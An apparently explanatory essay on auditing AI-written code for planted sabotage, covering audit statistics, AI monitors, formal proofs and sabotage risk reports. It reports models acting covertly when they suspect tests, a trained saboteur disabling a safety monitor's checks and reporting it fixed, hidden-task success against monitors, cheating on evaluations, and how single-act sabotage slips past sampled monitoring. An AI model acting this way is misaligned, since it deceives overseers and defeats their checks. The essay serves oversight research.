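In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini often acted covertly even in runs where it said it might be in a test. This gives some reason to doubt that audits deter models, but it doesn't show that deterrence fails, because a model can suspect a test without expecting a penalty. A company could test deterrence more directly by giving a model the same tempting task many times, varying only the audit rate and the stated consequences, and comparing how often it sabotages the work.

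Even an agent that responds to the odds of being caught might switch to sabotage that needs fewer acts. With 3% sampling and 40% sensitivity, the audit could deter it from a campaign of 250 acts, but a single flaw would still have a 98.8% chance of getting through.

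## What may a reader believe after a clean audit?

Suppose a code base of 100,000 functions contains one planted flaw, and a reviewer who recognises 40% of flaws examines 3,000 of the functions. The audit will come out clean 98.8% of the time. It will also come out clean if there is no flaw at all, so the result barely helps a reader tell the two cases apart. The certificate nevertheless has a 95% confidence level, which readers can easily attach to the wrong claim. Three claims in particular get confused:

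- The procedure gives a false limit in at most 5% of audits.
- The flaw rate in this code is probably below 1%.
- This code contains no sabotage.

The first follows from how the auditor drew the sample, provided the reviewer is reliable. The second also requires a prior, a judgement made before the audit about likely flaw rates. A clean sample of ordinary size is almost no evidence for the third.

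### What the 95% refers to

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls the step from the first claim to the second the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and illustrates it with a deliberately useless procedure. In an equivalent procedure for code audits, an auditor rolls a 20-sided die without looking at the code. On a 1, the auditor certifies that there are no flaws. On any other number, the auditor certifies that at most 100,000 of the 100,000 functions are flawed, which is always true. This procedure is wrong at most 5% of the time, so its certificates have 95% confidence, but a roll of 1 is no reason to believe the code is flawless.

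A real sample is evidence, but how much a reader should believe depends on how often the auditor sees bad code. Suppose a company audits 1,000 large batches of code by randomly sampling 299 functions from each, and its reviewer never makes a mistake. In 900 batches, slightly more than 1% of functions are flawed, and the other 100 batches have no flaws. About 45 of the bad batches will produce a clean sample, as will all 100 good ones. The auditor will then certify 145 batches as having a flaw rate below 1%, and 45 of those certificates, or 31%, will be false. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level, because only 45 of the 1,000 audits gave a false limit. If 100 batches were bad and 900 were good, only about 5 of 905 certificates would be false.

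The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection when Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, and asked whether they were a "confidence trick". As Morey and colleagues recount, Bowley argued that a reader learns only that either the limit holds or something improbable has happened. The reader needs a prior to judge which is more likely. Neyman agreed that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. He meant the method as a rule for acting that keeps errors rare in the long run.

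*Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) partly defends the everyday reading. If one of 50 students has won a random draw and nobody knows which one, it still makes sense to give each student a 1 in 50 chance. A limit from a random sample could be treated the same way, but only until somebody sees the sample. In the example above, 4.5% of all the limits are false, but all the false ones come from clean samples, so a limit from a clean sample is false more than 4.5% of the time.

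Sometimes the two readings give the same number. If a reader starts out thinking that every flaw rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then after a clean sample of 299 functions, the probability that the rate is below 1% is about 95%. *P values, confidence intervals, or confidence levels for hypotheses?* (2009) argues that it is reasonable to treat a confidence level as a probability in such cases. But hardly anyone thinks that an agent is as likely to write flaws into 90% of its functions as into 1%.

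Experts make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and more experienced people did no better. Critics dispute parts of that questionnaire, but later studies using it reported similar difficulties. So a company can't assume that its customers, or even its engineers, will read a certificate correctly.

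### Updating on a clean audit

For a single planted flaw, Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clean audit exactly. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the code contains one planted flaw, and let d be the probability that the audit would find it. If the code contains nothing else that the reviewer would report, the probability after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

In this example, the probability of a planted flaw before the audit, p, is 1%. If the reviewer samples 3,000 of the 100,000 functions with a sensitivity of 40%, d is 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012, and a clean audit lowers the probability from 1% to 0.99%. If the reviewer reads all 100,000 functions with a sensitivity of 90%, d is 0.9, and a clean audit lowers the probability to 0.10%.

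| Probability before the audit | After a clean sample of 3,000 (sensitivity 40%) | After a clean reading of everything (sensitivity 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.010% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 9.1% |

The sample changes the probability of sabotage so little mainly because it leaves out 97% of the code. Even a perfect reviewer of 3,000 functions would lower that probability only from 1% to 0.97%. Reading all the code is far more informative, but only if the reviewer's 90% chance of recognising a flaw applies to the one that is there. If that chance is 5%, reading everything lowers the probability only to 0.95%.

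### Where the prior could come from

Searching for a lost object involves the same calculation. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they then made a probability map for the French investigators. They could not count frequencies for a single crash, so they combined three sources and chose the weights by judgement. They gave 35% to the assumption that the wreck could be anywhere within 40 nautical miles of the last known position, 35% to data from nine earlier accidents, and 30% to a simulation that traced recovered bodies back to the crash site. They then reduced the probability of each location according to how likely the failed searches were to have found the wreck if it was there, which is the update used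 above.

Searchers found the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in 2011, after a week. The year before, they had searched a rectangle that oceanographers described as a "95% confidence zone", but the wreck was not in it. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that an earlier acoustic search seems to have passed over the crash site without detecting anything. If Stone and colleagues had treated that area as cleared, the searchers would not have found the wreck there.

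Unlike the investigators, who knew there was a wreck, a code auditor needs a prior for whether a flaw exists at all. That prior could come from the rate of sabotage per task. If agents plant a flaw once in a million tasks, a code base that took 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of containing one. But by the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about three million tasks in which a perfect monitor found no sabotage. Like the audit itself, this estimate needs a very large sample because sabotage is rare.

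None of the experiments and incidents described earlier measures how often agents sabotage ordinary work, so they are poor evidence for that rate. The 1% used here is an illustration, because nobody has the data to defend it as an estimate.

Whatever the prior, the clean sample multiplies the odds of a planted flaw by 0.988, and the full reading multiplies them by 0.1. But the final probability depends on the prior, and the 1% used here is invented. A reader who thinks 1% is far too low can use another row of the table, though the sample will still barely change the probability.

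Another response is to state only the part of the prior one can defend. Salako and Muhammad (2025) do this for safety-critical software in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor uses whatever evidence exists to give probabilities for a few broad ranges of the failure rate, then reports the worst result from all the priors that fit those probabilities.

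This caution requires much more testing. In one of their examples, the assessor wants a probability of about 99% that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure, while one who commits to only part of that prior needs between about 39,000 and 47,000.

By the same approach, a clean audit may not lower the probability of sabotage at all. Suppose an auditor can defend a 99% probability, before the audit, that the code has no planted flaw, but cannot defend any minimum chance that the reviewer would recognise a flaw on reading it. In the worst case, the reviewer cannot recognise the flaw, so the probability of sabotage stays at 1% however much code they read.

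*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as successful tests accumulate, when the prior evidence is weak and test results may depend on each other. Code auditors have a related reason for doubt, because a reviewer who cannot recognise sabotage would also produce a long series of clean results.

### What keeps a certificate valid

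For even the modest claim about the procedure to hold, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the auditor to fix the detector and the audit rule before anyone sees the reviewer's verdicts on the sample.

A team can easily break the condition on the detector while trying to improve it. Suppose 5% of the unflagged functions have an ordinary defect, and a sample of 300 includes 15 of them. The team adds rules that flag those 15 and recalculates from the same sample. The true defect rate among unflagged functions is still almost 5%, but the recalculated upper limit is about 1% because the 285 functions left in the sample are all clean.

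The audit rule covers the sample size, when to stop, and what counts as a flaw. The definition of a flaw is especially easy to adjust after the fact in an audit for sabotage. Code alone rarely proves intent, so if the reviewer finds a missing security check, the team can call it an honest mistake and report a sample free of sabotage. The team could explain away almost any finding this way. It is safer to count every serious flaw, whatever its apparent motive. The auditor may choose a target later, though, because the calculated limit does not depend on the target.

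Fixing a flaw does not make the sample clean. If a perfect reviewer checks a random sample of 300 from 100,000 functions and finds one flawed, the limit at 95% confidence is about 1,570 flawed functions, compared with about 990 for a clean sample. Repairing that function lowers the limit by one. To claim a lower limit than that, the team needs a fresh sample and a plan, made in advance, for repeated testing. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar result by Littlewood and Wright for software tests. After a failure and a repair, counting the failure and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than starting again. In the example above, one failure raises the total number of demands needed from 4,602 to 9,229, if all failure rates are assumed equally likely at the start.

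The certificate must also state which code it covers. A company might audit one code base and then describe all its software as certified. Applying the result to only part of the audited code base can be just as misleading. If a perfect reviewer finds no flaws in a sample of 3,000 functions, the upper bound for the whole code base is 98 flawed functions, or about 0.1%. All 98 could be among the 5,000 functions that handle payments, where they would make up about 2%.

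As with batches of pull requests, a certificate does not transfer to later code or to a new model version. A version change is easy to miss, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name. A new version of an AI reviewer is also a problem, because its sensitivity may differ.

### Checking results along the way

Auditors often want to look at the results as they come in, and they can do so without any statistical correction if they will give up at the first flaw. They would get a false limit, one below the code's actual flaw rate, only after a clean run so long that code with that flaw rate produces it less than 5% of the time.

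An auditor who wants to continue after finding a flaw, and to be able to stop at any point, needs a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of limits, one after each inspection, that all hold together with at least 95% probability. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct one for finite collections. In their example, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and after 61 draws an observer can conclude that green is in the majority. The method uses a prior, but a bad choice of prior makes the limits wider, not invalid.

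The flexibility raises the upper limit on the number of flaws. If the method starts by treating every possible number of flaws as equally likely, a clean sample of 3,000 gives a limit of about 360 flawed functions instead of 98. *RiLACS* (2021) applies confidence sequences to election audits, where officials can keep sampling for extra assurance without exceeding the risk limit.

### Rate and severity

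A low flaw rate can still mean a large loss. At a rate of 0.01%, 100,000 functions contain ten flaws, and one may be enough to cause a disaster. A code base with 100 flaws that cost $1,000 each will lose $100,000. One of the same size with a single flaw that costs $10 million has a flaw rate a hundred times lower but a loss a hundred times higher.

Severity also affects whether an audit is worth its cost. With a 1% chance of a planted flaw that would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000. The sample of 3,000 has a 1.2% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, so about 500 hours of reading prevents $1,200 of that loss on average. If the flaw would cost $1 billion, the same sample prevents $120,000 on average and may well be worth doing, although it would still miss the flaw 98.8% of the time. For most companies, finding ordinary defects is a better reason to do the audit.

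### A model certificate

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari end their worked example with a single sentence that reports the share of items flagged, the limit on misses and the minimum recall, all at 95% confidence. That is correct under their assumptions, but a customer who saw only that sentence would not know what the assumptions were. For the sample of 3,000 functions, a certificate in plain words could read:

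> We froze version 4.2, listed its 100,000 functions, and then drew 3,000 at random. An independent reviewer read them and found no flaws. Assuming that the reviewer recognises at least 40% of flaws of every kind, we conclude that at most 248 functions are flawed. If that assumption is right, our method gives a true limit in at least 95% of audits. We based the 40% on tests with known flaws, but a well-disguised flaw may be harder to recognise. This certificate does not cover build scripts, configuration, outside packages, flaws that arise only from several functions together, or any later change. If the code contained one planted flaw, this audit had at most a 3% chance of finding it, so the result is almost no evidence that the code is free of sabotage.

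Three shorter versions would claim too much:

- "There is a 95% probability that at most 248 functions are flawed." This turns the success rate of the method into a probability about this code, which requires a prior.
- "We are 95% confident that the code contains no sabotage." This replaces a limit of 248 with a limit of zero.
- "Code written by our agents is more than 99.7% safe." This extends a result about one version to everything the agents write, and treats the share of sound functions as a measure of safety.

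## What else could reveal a single planted flaw?

A random sample of ordinary size will almost certainly miss a single planted flaw, so a company that worries about one needs evidence that doesn't depend on sampling the flawed function. It could have an AI model read all the code. It could also prove that the code has certain properties, estimate how often the model that wrote the code would sabotage its work, or test that model directly.

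### AI review of all the code

An AI reviewer that reads every function removes sampling error. It can read each function together with the code it calls, which lets it catch some flaws that no single function contains. But false alarms become a serious problem.

Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of flagging a planted flaw and also flags 5% of sound functions. In a code base of 100,000 functions with at most one planted flaw, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 830 hours, compared with 500 hours for a random sample of 3,000 functions, but the chance that a person looks at the flaw would rise from 3% to 90%. If only one code base in 100 contains a planted flaw, people would check about 550,000 alarms for each planted flaw they reached.

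| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 functions | Hours to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16,000 | 2,667 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 833 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 17 |

(Dong's auditor reached the 16% rate when it read each function eight times.)

Having the AI read the code probably costs less than having programmers check its alarms. If we assume that the AI costs 10 cents per function and a programmer costs $100 per hour, reading everything costs $10,000 and checking the alarms costs about $83,000. Halving the false-alarm rate would then save about eight times as much as halving the price of the AI.

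A second AI reviewer could examine only the alarms. If it dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps a real one 90% of the time, about 250 alarms remain, which a person can check in 42 hours. The chance that the alarms include the planted flaw falls from 90% to 81%. If the person recognises it 80% of the time, the process finds the flaw 65% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes at each stage are independent.

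Ordinary defects make such a review easier to justify. If the code also contains 1,000 of them and the reviewer flags 90%, about 900 of some 5,850 alarms are real. A team that fixes every real defect the reviewer flags will also remove a planted flaw if it is among them.

Anthropic already reviews its agents' work in stages. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 described a Claude model that searches the records of coding sessions for misaligned actions. For more than 90% of employees, the model checks at least 10% of their agents' edits and commands. It raises about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm, and another tool summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 alarms.

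In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks and at least 98% in two smaller sets. Anthropic did not test the filter that comes after it, so the sensitivity of the whole process is unknown. Unlike an auditor of finished code, the supervisor sees what the agent did, so it can catch sabotage that the final version of a function would not reveal.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program. It needs precise rules for the programming language and a *specification*, which states what must be true when the program starts and when it ends. A typical proof shows that if the starting condition holds and the program finishes, the final condition holds too.

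Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that adds up the numbers from N down to 1. At each step, it adds a counter to a running total and lowers the counter by one. The claim to prove is that from a total of S and a counter of M, the loop ends with a total of S + M(M + 1)/2. One step changes the total to S + M and the counter to M − 1, so the proof has to show that

(S + M) + (M − 1)M/2 = S + M(M + 1)/2

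Both sides are equal for every M. The proof therefore covers every starting number from zero upwards, which no amount of testing could do.

But the proof covers only what the specification states. If an agent writes a specification that applies only when N is zero, the computer will accept a valid proof that doesn't cover any positive number. Zhai and colleagues had agents write specifications for 31 small programs in a language with altered rules, where a minus sign might mean addition. Under two of the three sets of instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna similarly proved its claim about an adding loop only for numbers up to zero. A separate check of the inputs rejected both claims. Across two models and three sets of instructions, the agents produced acceptable specifications and proofs for 15 to 19 of the 31 programs.

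The rules and definitions behind a proof can also be wrong. Zhai and colleagues had agents write programs for 164 standard Python tasks and prove them correct. At an intermediate stage, an AI auditor fully approved 97 of the results and raised concerns about the other 67. It approved all 164 after two targeted repairs, one of which corrected a definition of white space that included only 4 of Python's 29 white-space characters. An early version of the language rules also gave the remainder of 7 divided by −3 as 1, whereas Python gives −2, so a proof based on that rule would have applied to a slightly different language.

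In the earlier test with 12 defective programs, one of the proofs relied on an added rule that skipped the faulty code and supplied the expected result. A company that asks its agents for proofs should therefore have someone else write or check the specifications and any added rules.

A specification meant to rule out sabotage would also have to cover more than a function's result, because a function can return the right answer and still send customer data to an outsider. A company could instead try to prove a security property of the whole program, such as that data leaves it only for approved addresses. Such a proof would rule out every violation of that property, even one that occurs only once or involves several functions.

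For now, proofs of real systems tend to be narrower than this. Zhai and colleagues proved that six operations in Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, fail, as intended, while the system is paused. The proofs cover only inputs within stated limits, and they assume one version of Ethereum's rules and unlimited computation. They are useful for checking that property, but a planted flaw could violate one that nobody thought to specify.

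### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

As calculated earlier, showing that a model sabotages fewer than one task in a million would require monitoring about three million tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, hopes to estimate such rates from a model's internal structure instead.

Given a detector for catastrophic outputs and a fixed distribution of inputs, the approach aims to estimate how often the detector would be triggered, even if this is too rare to see in testing. Suppose a catastrophic output occurs only when three events happen inside the network, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the events are independent, all three happen once in a billion runs. Ruling out such a rate directly takes about three billion runs, but each event would occur about ten times in 10,000 runs, so the three rates are easy to estimate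 separately. It is harder to show that the events are independent, or to work out how they depend on each other. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is a reason not to assume independence.

In 2024, ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested two ways to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular, very unlikely word when given random text. One searches for inputs that make the word more likely, then corrects for having favoured those inputs. The other measures the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme ones. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did best. But a search works only if it can find the relevant inputs, which may be impossible if the behaviour has a well-hidden trigger.

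ARC has since tried to develop methods that use an explanation of the network to do at least as well as sampling. It has such a method for a simplified geometric problem, estimating the probability that a random point satisfies many random linear conditions at once. It also believes it can handle networks with random weights and random inputs, though the proof is unfinished. It has made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. These networks are far simpler than any model that writes software.

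Even a perfect estimate for random inputs would not cover inputs that somebody chooses. Suppose a model plants flaws in response to only one input in 10¹⁸. The correct estimate for random inputs is then 10⁻¹⁸, but anyone who knows that input can make the model plant a flaw every time. The same problem can arise without an attacker if real tasks differ from the assumed distribution. ARC concedes that its method can't be expected to be accurate when an adversary chooses the context.

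A good enough explanation might still help, because it could reveal a mechanism for sabotage that no test had triggered. But estimating how often a model plants disguised flaws also requires a detector that can recognise them, so this method does not avoid the problem of sensitivity.

### Testing the model that wrote the code

A company can also look for signs of sabotage in the model's behaviour. Before releasing a new model, Anthropic has an AI agent put it through many simulated situations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this process would expose a model that was trying to sabotage the company.

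They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. The training examples came from a model instructed to sabotage that work, subtly for two of the saboteurs and as destructively as possible for the third. Two other models had no sabotage training. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs.

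He got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported the problem as fixed.

On its own, the auditing agent identified only the most destructive saboteur. It almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left this out of its overall summaries. The two models' average scores did not stand out, because even the benign models misbehaved in various ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less.

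The saboteurs were an easy case because nobody had trained them to hide. Some stated their intentions outright, and they also sabotaged coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. A covert saboteur might do neither, and might behave well whenever it suspected a test. There were also only three saboteurs. Even if they were a random sample of overt saboteurs, catching all three would show only that the audit catches at least 37% of overt saboteurs, at 95% confidence.

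A clean audit of a model is evidence about everything that model writes, so it could lower the estimated probability of sabotage in many code bases at once. But finding no sabotage in 2,100 transcripts of one model would rule out only rates above about 0.14% in situations like those tested. A model that sabotages one task in a million would almost certainly pass. The audit also doesn't rule out that someone will later tell a well-behaved model to plant a flaw.

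### How sabotage risk reports combine the evidence

Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence in its sabotage risk reports. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These ratings describe the risk that a model's own actions contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, not the chance that some function contains a planted flaw.

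The case for Opus 4.6 has four main claims:

- Anthropic's training is unlikely to give a model consistent, dangerous goals.
- Tests found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
- Its ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans is too limited for it to do much harm without the monitors noticing.

Anthropic cites the overt-saboteur test in support of the third claim. It also reports an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was told to complete a hidden task during ordinary work while another model monitored it. Opus 4.6 succeeded unnoticed in 18% of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of succeeding unnoticed five times in a row would be only 0.02%. But the result offers little reassurance about a saboteur that needs to succeed only once, because its chance would be 18%.

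The same distinction matters for backdoors that a model might plant for later models to use. Anthropic expects a harmful one to take a lot of planning or many attempts, and argues that catching a fairly small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others. This reasoning is sound for repeated sabotage, but if the first attempt works and the model stops, there may be no further attempts to catch. Anthropic then has to rely on the evidence that the model lacks such goals, human review of code before it enters shared code bases, and network controls that make a backdoor harder to use.

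Monitoring adds less protection against a single act. If the supervisor checks 10% of edits and recognises 91% of the sabotage in them, it would flag a given act about 9% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the supervisor also looks back at earlier actions in the same session. Staff are a weak additional check at this stage. Anthropic found that most of them let agents change code without asking, and that they approve commands with little caution because almost all of them are harmless.

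METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the case. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and accepted the conclusion about backdoors. But it was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. Its main concern was that the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them. METR also criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, including cheating on METR's tasks, and thought there could be more.

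METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring from 10% to nearly 100% and try to defeat its own review processes. By the same calculation, full monitoring would raise the chance of flagging a single act from about 9% to about 91%. It could also produce up to 100,000 alarms a week, so Anthropic would need a much better filter or many more people to read the transcripts.

METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but weak evidence against a planted flaw, which may cause no incident until somebody exploits it. METR was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR changed only the wording of one minor point at Anthropic's request. METR also reviewed a revised version of the report, in which Anthropic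 had resolved some of METR's objections.

### What changed with newer models

Anthropic planned to publish a company-wide assessment every three to six months, starting with its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable and worked with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these were acceptable for this model but not for more capable ones.

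Tests before deployment can also miss worrying behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting it work widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use.

In June, Anthropic (2026) put the alignment risk from its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, at "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The August assessment also covered Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

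Part of the August argument again depends on repetition. Anthropic reasons that a model would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that monitors would see many attempts and detect at least one, and that staff could then limit the harm. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice. He points out that its models had broken into real websites during evaluations, and that Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after a similar incident at OpenAI.

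According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company reported that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The letter also says that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic already had the records that revealed the incidents, so a sensitive monitor would have helped little unless somebody ran it on them.

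Combining a model audit, a monitor and a code review helps less when they tend to fail together. One unusually deceptive model, for instance, can defeat all three. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its August report, saying that if its models were good at acting covertly, many of its other claims would fail too.
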